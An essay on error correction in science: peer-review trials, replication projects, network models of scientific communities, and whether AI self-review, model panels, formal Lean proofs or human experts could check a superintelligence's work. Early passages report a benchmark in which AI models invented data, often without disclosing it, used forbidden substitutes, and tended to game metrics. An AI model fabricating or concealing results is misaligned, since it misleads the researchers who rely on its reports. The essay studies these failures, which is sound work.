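Some models noticed the problem and carried on. Kimi, a Chinese model, found a sudden jump in a series of flame speeds that contradicted the expected physics. It treated the jump as the boundary between two kinds of combustion and offered four physical explanations, without considering that the measurement might be wrong. A human scientist attached to a theory might have done much the same.

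Every task was a trap, so the 34.2% doesn't estimate how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary research. The rate also varied widely between traps. No model tuned its work on the test data or reported only the favourable measures, both of which data scientists commonly warn against. But 95% of runs had problems when the task forbade substitutes for a particular tool or method.

More capable models tended to commit less misconduct, but the pattern was uneven. Claude committed misconduct in one of 33 tasks, GPT in two, DeepSeek in three and Kimi in 12. DeepSeek did so in only two more tasks than Claude, although it was weaker on standard tests. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these rates are probably out of date.

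Yang and colleagues then removed the instructions that pressed the models to finish. The models invented data just as often as before, but they disclosed it more often, so undisclosed invention fell from 20.6% to 3.2%.

### Which causes would greater capability remove?

Human scientists make mistakes because they get tired, forget things, grow attached to theories and need results to advance their careers. AI systems make mistakes for different reasons: training leaves odd gaps in their abilities, they invent facts, they exploit flaws in the metrics they optimize, and every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

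Greater capability should remove most mistakes of attention and memory. A computer doesn't tire, and a capable system could examine all 200 pages of Wiles's manuscript with equal care. Current models still err more often as a task gets longer. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers improve from one project to the next without building up knowledge of method. Neither problem looks fundamental, because a system can keep records and restart from a confirmed result.

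Models invent facts for two reasons. A model that guesses because it doesn't know the answer should guess less as it learns more and gets better at looking things up. But the models in SciIntegrity-Bench invented data even though they could see that the file was empty. Yang and colleagues think that training rewards models for producing something but not for stopping. Scientists have a similar career incentive when journals prefer positive results. More intelligence doesn't change what a reward encourages, and it may make the resulting mistakes more convincing. It also doesn't remove the incentive to game a measure, which a more capable system would probably do better.

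A machine has no reputation to protect, but it can still keep repeating a mistake. KataGo's network didn't change between games, so it lost to the same trick hundreds of times, whereas a person would probably have caught on after a few losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program learn as it encounters new attacks. A superintelligence that learned continually might abandon a mistaken belief much sooner than most people do.

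naml.us' *Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes a more optimistic argument, that an advanced AI could avoid nearly all serious errors whenever it wanted to. This extends von Neumann's result about unreliable computer parts to reasoning. People correct themselves unevenly: they soon notice a misspelt word but may hold a false political belief for decades. An AI could think loosely when it needed new ideas, then go back over the important conclusions rigorously.

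This should work well for inconsistent errors, and the chess results support it, but the checks must be able to recognise the error. KataGo's search is a form of checking, but it uses the same network to judge the positions it examines, so even searching ten million positions per move didn't reliably expose the mistake.

Shared weaknesses may therefore be the hardest to remove. Wang and colleagues' attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs that other teams had built. Human scientists have more varied backgrounds and motives. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), Hermann was defending the view that any scientific account of the world must include causality. Her attachment to it gave her a reason to look for a flaw in a proof that most physicists accepted, and that a thousand copies of one model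 might all have accepted.

KataGo had been in public use for about three years, and many professionals were using it, when Wang and colleagues published their attack. They found the weakness by training a program to look for it. Developers could run such a search before relying on a new system, and might then find its weaknesses in weeks instead of years. But in Go, each new search revealed another way to win.

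## How human science catches its mistakes

People outside the project found KataGo's weakness by looking for it. Human science also relies on outsiders to catch mistakes. The best-known method is peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a paper to a few other specialists, usually anonymous, and asks whether to publish it.

People credit peer review with several jobs. Reviewers look for errors and suggest improvements. Their decisions also influence which papers get attention, because nobody can read everything and many readers start with the most selective journals. Acceptance certifies a paper to people who can't judge it themselves, such as journalists, and gives its authors the credit they need to get jobs and grants. Peer review could do some of these jobs well and others badly. For example, reviewers might pick out the most important papers but miss most of the errors in them.

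Other checks begin after publication. Scientists can try to replicate a result by testing the same claim with new data. Anyone who reads the paper can publish an objection, as Hermann did with von Neumann's proof. Scientists also find errors when they rely on a result for some other purpose and it doesn't work.

Peer review is a recent addition to these checks. Godlee points out in *Making Reviewers Visible* that peer review before publication has existed in biomedical science only since the Second World War. By then, medical researchers had shown that germs cause disease and had discovered insulin and penicillin.

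### Papers with planted errors

It is hard to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many a paper contains. So in a trial reported in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, half found two errors or fewer, 16% found none and nobody found more than five. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't improve the reviews.

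Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial, with 607 of the BMJ's reviewers, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Some of the reviewers received training, and all were due to review the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the average number of major errors found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0 per paper. Trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio's summary.

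Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each finds a third of the errors, independently of the others, two reviewers together find 56% and three find 70%. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The trials may also underestimate what reviewers notice, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list more. Combining reviews also helps when the reviewers are AI systems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

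Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, complaining that no study seems too badly done to end up in print. If he is right, reviewers influence where a paper appears more than whether it appears, so peer review is more useful for ranking papers than for keeping errors out of the literature.

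### How often published results hold up

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports replications of 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven of the original studies found a statistically significant effect, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect, and the effects were on average half as large as in the original studies.

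A more recent project, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences more broadly. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. About 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and most of the rest showed no clear effect. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In a simple two-variable comparison, a correlation of 0.25 means one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and 0.10 means 1%.

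A failed replication doesn't prove that the original study was wrong. The new study may differ in some way that matters, or miss a real effect by chance. Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, some of which had probably benefited from luck, so somewhat weaker results were likely even if every original study was sound. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

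Other tests use the original data. A reproduction repeats the same analysis, and a robustness test tries other reasonable analyses. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives SCORE's results for both. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on economics and political science research from journals that require authors to share their data and code.

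| Project | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE | Same data, same analysis, 143 papers | 74% reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| SCORE | Same data, other reasonable analyses, 100 papers | 74% of reanalyses led to the original conclusion |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Same data, same analysis | More than 85% of claims reproduced |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Same data, other reasonable analyses | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction |

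Sharing data and code makes a paper much easier to reproduce. In SCORE, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when their authors had shared both, compared with 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the data from public sources. But authors had made their data available for only 24% of the 600 papers SCORE examined, so an outsider couldn't have done even the simplest check on most of them.

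### Errors in AI papers

AI papers also contain many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and faulty calculations, and another removed false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers.

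To measure the system's accuracy, the researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 316 came only from papers in which the system had flagged something serious, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

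Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. But the system flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, which could change a result or mislead readers, in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. In one paper on optimal control, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The researchers' judgments of which confirmed mistakes were substantive often differed from the system's. The researchers classed 86 as substantive and the system classed 76, but only 62 were in both groups.

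The number of mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer papers don't explain the whole rise, since the number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The system might be less accurate on newer papers, or newer papers might contain more mathematics to get wrong. Bianchi and colleagues suspect haste and overworked reviewers. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026.

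AI advanced very quickly over these years even though peer reviewers missed several mistakes in a typical paper. One likely reason is that few papers have much influence, and developers test a method in their own code before they rely on it. A wrong formula in a paper does little damage if the program behind the paper is correct or if nobody uses the formula.

### Did science need decades to correct itself?

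A sceptic could reply that science survived so many errors only because it had decades to correct them. The dates partly support this. The 2015 psychology project tested studies published in 2008, and SCORE's results appeared 8 to 17 years after the papers it tested.

A medical error lasted even longer. In 1954 a researcher examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most scientists then gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But the researcher had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain that already existed in the 1950s.

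Checking did not take most of that time in either field. The Association for Psychological Science's *Report Demonstrates Need for Improved Reproducibility in Psychological Science* reports that more than 270 researchers completed all 100 replications in just over three years. For much of the time before that, probably nobody was testing most of those studies. The ulcer researchers needed a better stain and a reason to try it, and neither required 25 years of evidence. Detection time includes the wait until somebody tests a result and the test itself, and the wait seems to have been longer here. A system that routinely tested its important results could shorten the wait a great deal, even if the tests stayed slow.

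Scientists could also have chosen better which findings to check. In SCORE, two groups of forecasters predicted which findings would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time, so people often suspected the weak findings before anyone had tried to replicate them. Three automated forecasting methods did worse, and none was consistently effective.

The sceptic's argument is stronger where the number of results grows faster than the capacity to check them. Submissions to ICLR grew nineteenfold in eight years, and the number of mistakes per published paper increased. Checking keeps up only if somebody devotes people or computing power to it. The social sciences can't show that a high error rate is compatible with rapid progress, because their errors may have slowed them considerably. AI research is better evidence that the two are compatible.

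Correcting an error also requires telling the people who heard it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a model in which a correction spreads less widely than the original mistake, because only people who have heard the mistake have a reason to pass the correction on. A laboratory that keeps its results in one shared record would have less trouble with this, since it could mark a result as wrong for everyone at once.

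### What a community can do that an individual can't

People who check their own work tend to repeat the reasoning that led them to the mistake. Wiles missed a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a reviewer found it. Another person may know different facts, use different methods or question an assumption the author never thought about.

Rivals also have a reason to look for mistakes, because scientists can make a reputation by refuting somebody else's theory but gain little by refuting their own. A community can therefore produce good criticism even if few of its members are open-minded about their own work. This fails when nobody benefits from checking. According to Tyner and colleagues, one popular explanation for low replication rates is a research culture that rewards interesting new findings and discourages error correction.

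Adding people doesn't help much if they copy one another. Zollman discusses a game in which a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Players take turns drawing from it in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose they know that two-thirds of the marbles are one colour, and each draws one marble and puts it back. The bag is mostly red, but the first two players happen to draw blue and announce "blue". The third player should say "blue" even after drawing red, because two blue draws outweigh one red. The same is true of everyone who follows, so their announcements add no information.

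With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong colour about 20% of the time, whether it has 20 players or 2,000. If 100 players each reported the marble they had drawn, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand games. In laboratory versions of the game, groups waste information this way, though a player who ignores the others sometimes helps.

### When sharing less helps

Scientists choose which evidence to collect, and this creates another danger. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, comparing an old treatment with a new one. The old treatment is well understood, so only work on the new one can show which is better. The researchers begin with different opinions, and each works on the treatment he or she thinks is more likely to be better.

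In fact the new treatment is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their odds fall to four-ninths of what they were.

| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results |
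|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody will test the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake, even though nobody has reasoned badly. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have run another experiment, which would have had a 60% chance of pointing the right way.

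Zollman simulated larger groups in which each researcher sees only certain colleagues' results. The groups that shared less found the better treatment more often but took longer. In a version described by jweisber, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Ten researchers who share everything find the better treatment in 89% of runs, and ten who each share with only two neighbours find it in 97%. Unlucky results mislead only part of the second group, and the rest continue testing.

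Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage depends on the problem being hard. They ran each version of the model at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers, the difference shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1% success rate, limited sharing led to the right answer in 100% of runs, compared with 99.12% for full sharing. But it took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing.

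A laboratory that had to work fast would rarely accept a delay of that size to avoid an error rate of 0.88%. It could instead run three groups of 100 researchers, sharing everything within each group and nothing between groups, and take the majority answer. If the groups were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time, after little more than 20 rounds. This would take three times as many researchers. A laboratory that can copy its researchers might easily supply them, but copies of the same model may not be independent.

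For hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other remedies that still let everyone see all the evidence. Researchers can keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, or require more data before they drop it. Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that the models match real scientific communities closely enough to justify advising scientists to share less. In a later review, Zollman accepts that diversity of opinion matters mainly for difficult problems, and adds that in several experiments with human volunteers, limiting information sometimes improved the group's performance.

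Too much diversity also does harm. A group needs to disagree long enough to test the alternatives, and then it needs to agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods that preserve diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works. In some of these models, researchers who start with extreme opinions and share little information never agree.

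### Which jobs any inquirer would need

Some of these arrangements exist because scientists are human. They need credit because they have careers, and many reviewers want anonymity because an author they criticise might later judge their own work. An AI system without a career would need neither credit nor anonymity. But without the rivalry that credit produces, it would need some other reason to challenge results it had already accepted.

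Ranking and certification exist because time is limited, which isn't only a human problem. A system that produced a million results a day couldn't recheck every one before each use, so it would have to decide which results to check most and record which checks each had passed. Journals are one way to do this, but the replication figures suggest that publication alone is a poor guide to whether a result is true.

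Any researcher that can make mistakes needs a way to find them, and the trials with planted errors suggest that human reviewers are bad at this. Replication and later use catch mistakes that reviewers miss, because they bring in new evidence. A superintelligence could replicate its results and build on them without a community. It would have more trouble getting criticism from someone with different assumptions, since a reasoner can't easily list assumptions it has never noticed. It would also have to keep testing some options it believed were inferior, which the four medical researchers failed to do.

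## What could do the work of peer review for a superintelligence

The quickest way for a system to check its work is to read it again. This needs no other reviewer and gets faster as the system does, but it worked badly for language models in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Some of the wrong options looked plausible, and the request for a review probably made the model more likely to switch to them.

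The models could often repair an answer once they knew it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the review as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the same mathematics problems. It had trouble telling which answers needed repair, and this matters more as accuracy rises. A model that is right 95.5% of the time has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a review helps only if the model is more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, that ratio must exceed 999.

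Self-review works better where a model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models SAT puzzles, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds. Reviewing their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, review turned up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model to take one of these tests, corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong, so it gained hardly anything.

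Models that reason step by step can also catch mistakes on the way to an answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model of this kind, recovered from planted errors in 42.7% of cases on one mathematics test and 81.9% on another. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 76% of 755 successful corrections by the related Qwen3-8B followed a visible sign of trouble, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the rest, the model rechecked a step with no obvious fault, which models without training in this kind of reasoning almost never did. A system would need to do this to catch a mistake like von Neumann's, because his doubtful assumption about averages didn't lead to a contradiction.

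Greater capability may even make the remaining mistakes harder to catch this way. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

### Giving the work to a copy

A system can also have a copy that took no part in producing its work review it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much this might help by placing the same error either in the user's question or in the model's own partial answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap, so the models already had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that rarely showed self-correction.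 *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues on similar grounds for reviewing work in a new session, where the model treats it as someone else's.

These results may overstate the value of a fresh reader, because the models had not made the errors in that test themselves. Tsui also took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A copy may criticise more readily than the original, but it probably lacks any knowledge the original lacked.

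Discussion between copies doesn't solve this problem either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems for two rounds. The copies got 83.0% right using nine responses per problem, while a vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Reviewers built by different companies should help more, provided they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when their designs and companies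 differed.

Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests, since two good models will give the same "wrong" answer if the answer key is mistaken. But the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

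Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. If the weaker checker also made every mistake the better one made, 5% would get past both, and the weaker checker would add nothing. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, 2.9% and 2.2% of false claims would get past both checkers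 in the example. Mixing families therefore helps, but it still lets through more than four times as many false claims as independent checkers would.

The benefit was even less clear in the actual tests. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4%.

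Larger panels soon reach a limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth if the average correlation between their errors is φ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to 2.5, and no panel could exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong on about one item in eleven. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but that probably doesn't fully explain the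 correlation, because the same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 votes for people.

A panel that reviews research needs only one reviewer, not a majority, to find an error, but shared blind spots still limit what it can find. In this invented example, each reviewer misses 30% of errors. In the right-hand column, 20% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest.

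| Reviewers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 100 | Practically none | 20% |

Adding an unrelated reviewer who finds only a third of errors, about as many as the BMJ's reviewers found, would reduce the 20% to about 13%, which no number of extra copies could do. A mediocre reviewer can therefore be more useful than an excellent one if the mediocre one misses different errors.

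Real panels probably fall between the two columns. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the AI systems together found more of the planted errors than the best one found alone, so different systems sometimes notice different errors.

Developers can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method takes only one extra question, but it can't detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

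### Automated review of code and papers

Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That share is better than it looks, because the bugs had already got past engineers whom Anthropic describes as among the best in the world at this work. But those engineers wrote the code and Claude reviewed it, so author and reviewer probably tended to miss different mistakes. Claude now writes most of the company's code. If a Claude reviewer tends to overlook the mistakes that a Claude author makes, it may catch a smaller share of future bugs.

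Bianchi and colleagues built an AI reviewer of scientific papers that found about twice the share of planted errors that the BMJ's human reviewers found, though the errors and the papers were different. It also checked 2,500 papers, which would have taken human reviewers years of combined work. But a reviewer that only reads a paper can't tell whether the researchers ran the experiment as described or whether their program matches its description.

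To find that out, someone has to rerun the work, and AI systems have become good at this. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model has to use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its findings. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. A laboratory that kept complete records could therefore have every result reproduced before anyone built on it. Much of academic science can't do this yet, because authors often don't share their data. Rerunning the same code exposes misreported numbers and missing steps, but it repeats any flaw in the experiment's design.

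### What a formal proof guarantees

With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It doesn't assess whether the theorem is plausible, so the author's preconceptions can't affect the check. It would reject a gap like the one in Wiles's first proof as reliably on page 200 as on page 1. The checker can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. But the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error were all among those without Lean code.

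Formal checking used to be far too slow for most research, because people had to write the formal proofs. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, contrasts an old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours that OpenAI needed to formalise its whole proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Individual mathematicians can now verify their own results this way too, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

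Lean's guarantee covers only the statement in the code. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both larger and smaller than 3 is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept its proof.

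Code can also prove less than the paper that comes with it. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a lesser result from the same paper.

In a similar case in December 2026, OpenAI released six papers about shapes that match a four-dimensional sphere in their overall form but differ from it when mathematicians do calculus on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the checker accepted a proof that one such shape exists. One is enough to refute a famous conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

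Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which can be very long. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state, because Lean's standard library doesn't yet contain all the necessary definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the basic types of symmetry. Xena reports that the file stating it draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked all of these definitions. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

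Checking a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The same author ran out of memory trying to check it at home and succeeded only on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the large-scale use of formal proofs but warn that a hasty effort could do lasting damage. A bad definition in a shared library might do such damage, because every later theorem that used it would be about the wrong thing.

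Formal proofs can do much of peer review's work of certifying results. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can rely on a result wherever it appeared. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals have accepted papers with machine-checked proofs by Axiom's AI. The editors didn't need referees to verify the machine-checked steps, but they still had to decide whether the theorems were worth publishing.

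### Review by less capable people

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. A SAT puzzle with 50 variables has more than a million billion possible answers. Finding one that works may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by going through the list of conditions once. If a superintelligence could present its results in a form that is this easy to check, its reviewers could be much less capable than it is.

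Some claims don't come with an answer that a reviewer can test. If the system reports that a puzzle has no solution, for example, there is no solution to check, and a proof could be extremely long. The same applies to claims that a new training method has no harmful side effects, or that no better design exists. The reviewer then has to trust the system's search or repeat it.

A reviewer who can check an answer only by working it out independently will also reject good work. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer wrong whenever they had got the question wrong. Suppose an author is right 95% of the time and a judge 80%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge will accept about 77% of all answers, and another 19% will be correct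 but rejected. Less than 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong, compared with 5% before the review. Such a judge is a useful filter if the system can tolerate losing a fifth of its correct results. The loss would be much more serious if it fell on the most original results, which are the hardest for a weaker judge to work out.

Two expert reviews from November 2026 show what people can still contribute after a computer has checked a proof. In the first, OpenAI gave five experts a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in a mathematically precise sense. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that they had affirmed the computer-checked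 version by 12 November, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, while the hard question for people is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The experts could do all this because they knew what the theorem was supposed to mean.

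The second review concerned lattice cryptography, a way of encrypting data that should resist quantum computers. A Claude model had found a faster quantum algorithm for some of the field's mathematical problems, and Lean had checked the proofs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US encryption standards based on lattices. The panel also expects the attack to improve. A proof that an algorithm is fast on very large problems doesn't establish whether it threatens a standard with keys of a given size, or how other researchers will develop the idea.

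Both cases were favourable for human reviewers because each result came with a machine-checked proof and concerned something that people had already defined. The physicists could see that a theorem was too weak because they had a definition of Yang–Mills theory to compare it with. If a superintelligence invented the concept as well as the proof, its reviewers would have no independent definition. They could still test the concept's predictions, but would find it harder to judge whether the system had asked the right question.

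There are also too few reviewers. On 25 November, the Yang–Mills committee released the rest of OpenAI's material marked as unassessed, and it couldn't promise to review every proof that other people had sent. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the computing for all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. A specialist's time to review one properly may well cost more than finding it did. The same article describes the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warned that AI companies are bypassing peer review. Even a company that wanted a full human review of every result would struggle to get one at this pace.

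A valid proof of the right theorem may still not give mathematicians the understanding they most want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Unlike a proof checker, a human referee can consider whether a paper explains why a theorem is true.

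This is mainly a loss for people, because a superintelligence might understand its proofs even if nobody else did. But a system that only collected proofs could also hurt its own progress. The idea behind a proof often helps with the next problem, and a research process that rewarded only solved problems would give the system little reason to look for such ideas.

### Experiment

These checks all examine reasoning or compare reasoners, so none can supply a missing fact. In 1880, a thousand copies of a capable physicist could have reviewed the theory of the ether and found it sound. Michelson and Morley's experiment later gave a result that hardly any of them would have expected. A reviewer's beliefs can influence which experiment is run and how its result is interpreted, but not the result itself. Experiment is therefore the best protection against assumptions that every available reviewer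 shares.

Experiments aren't infallible, because the experimenter's reasoning can still be wrong. Michelson overestimated the effect he was looking for in 1881, and a review of his calculation would have caught the error before he built anything. After his later experiment with Morley, physicists could still keep the ether theory by adding another assumption. Experiments and reviews are therefore most useful together.

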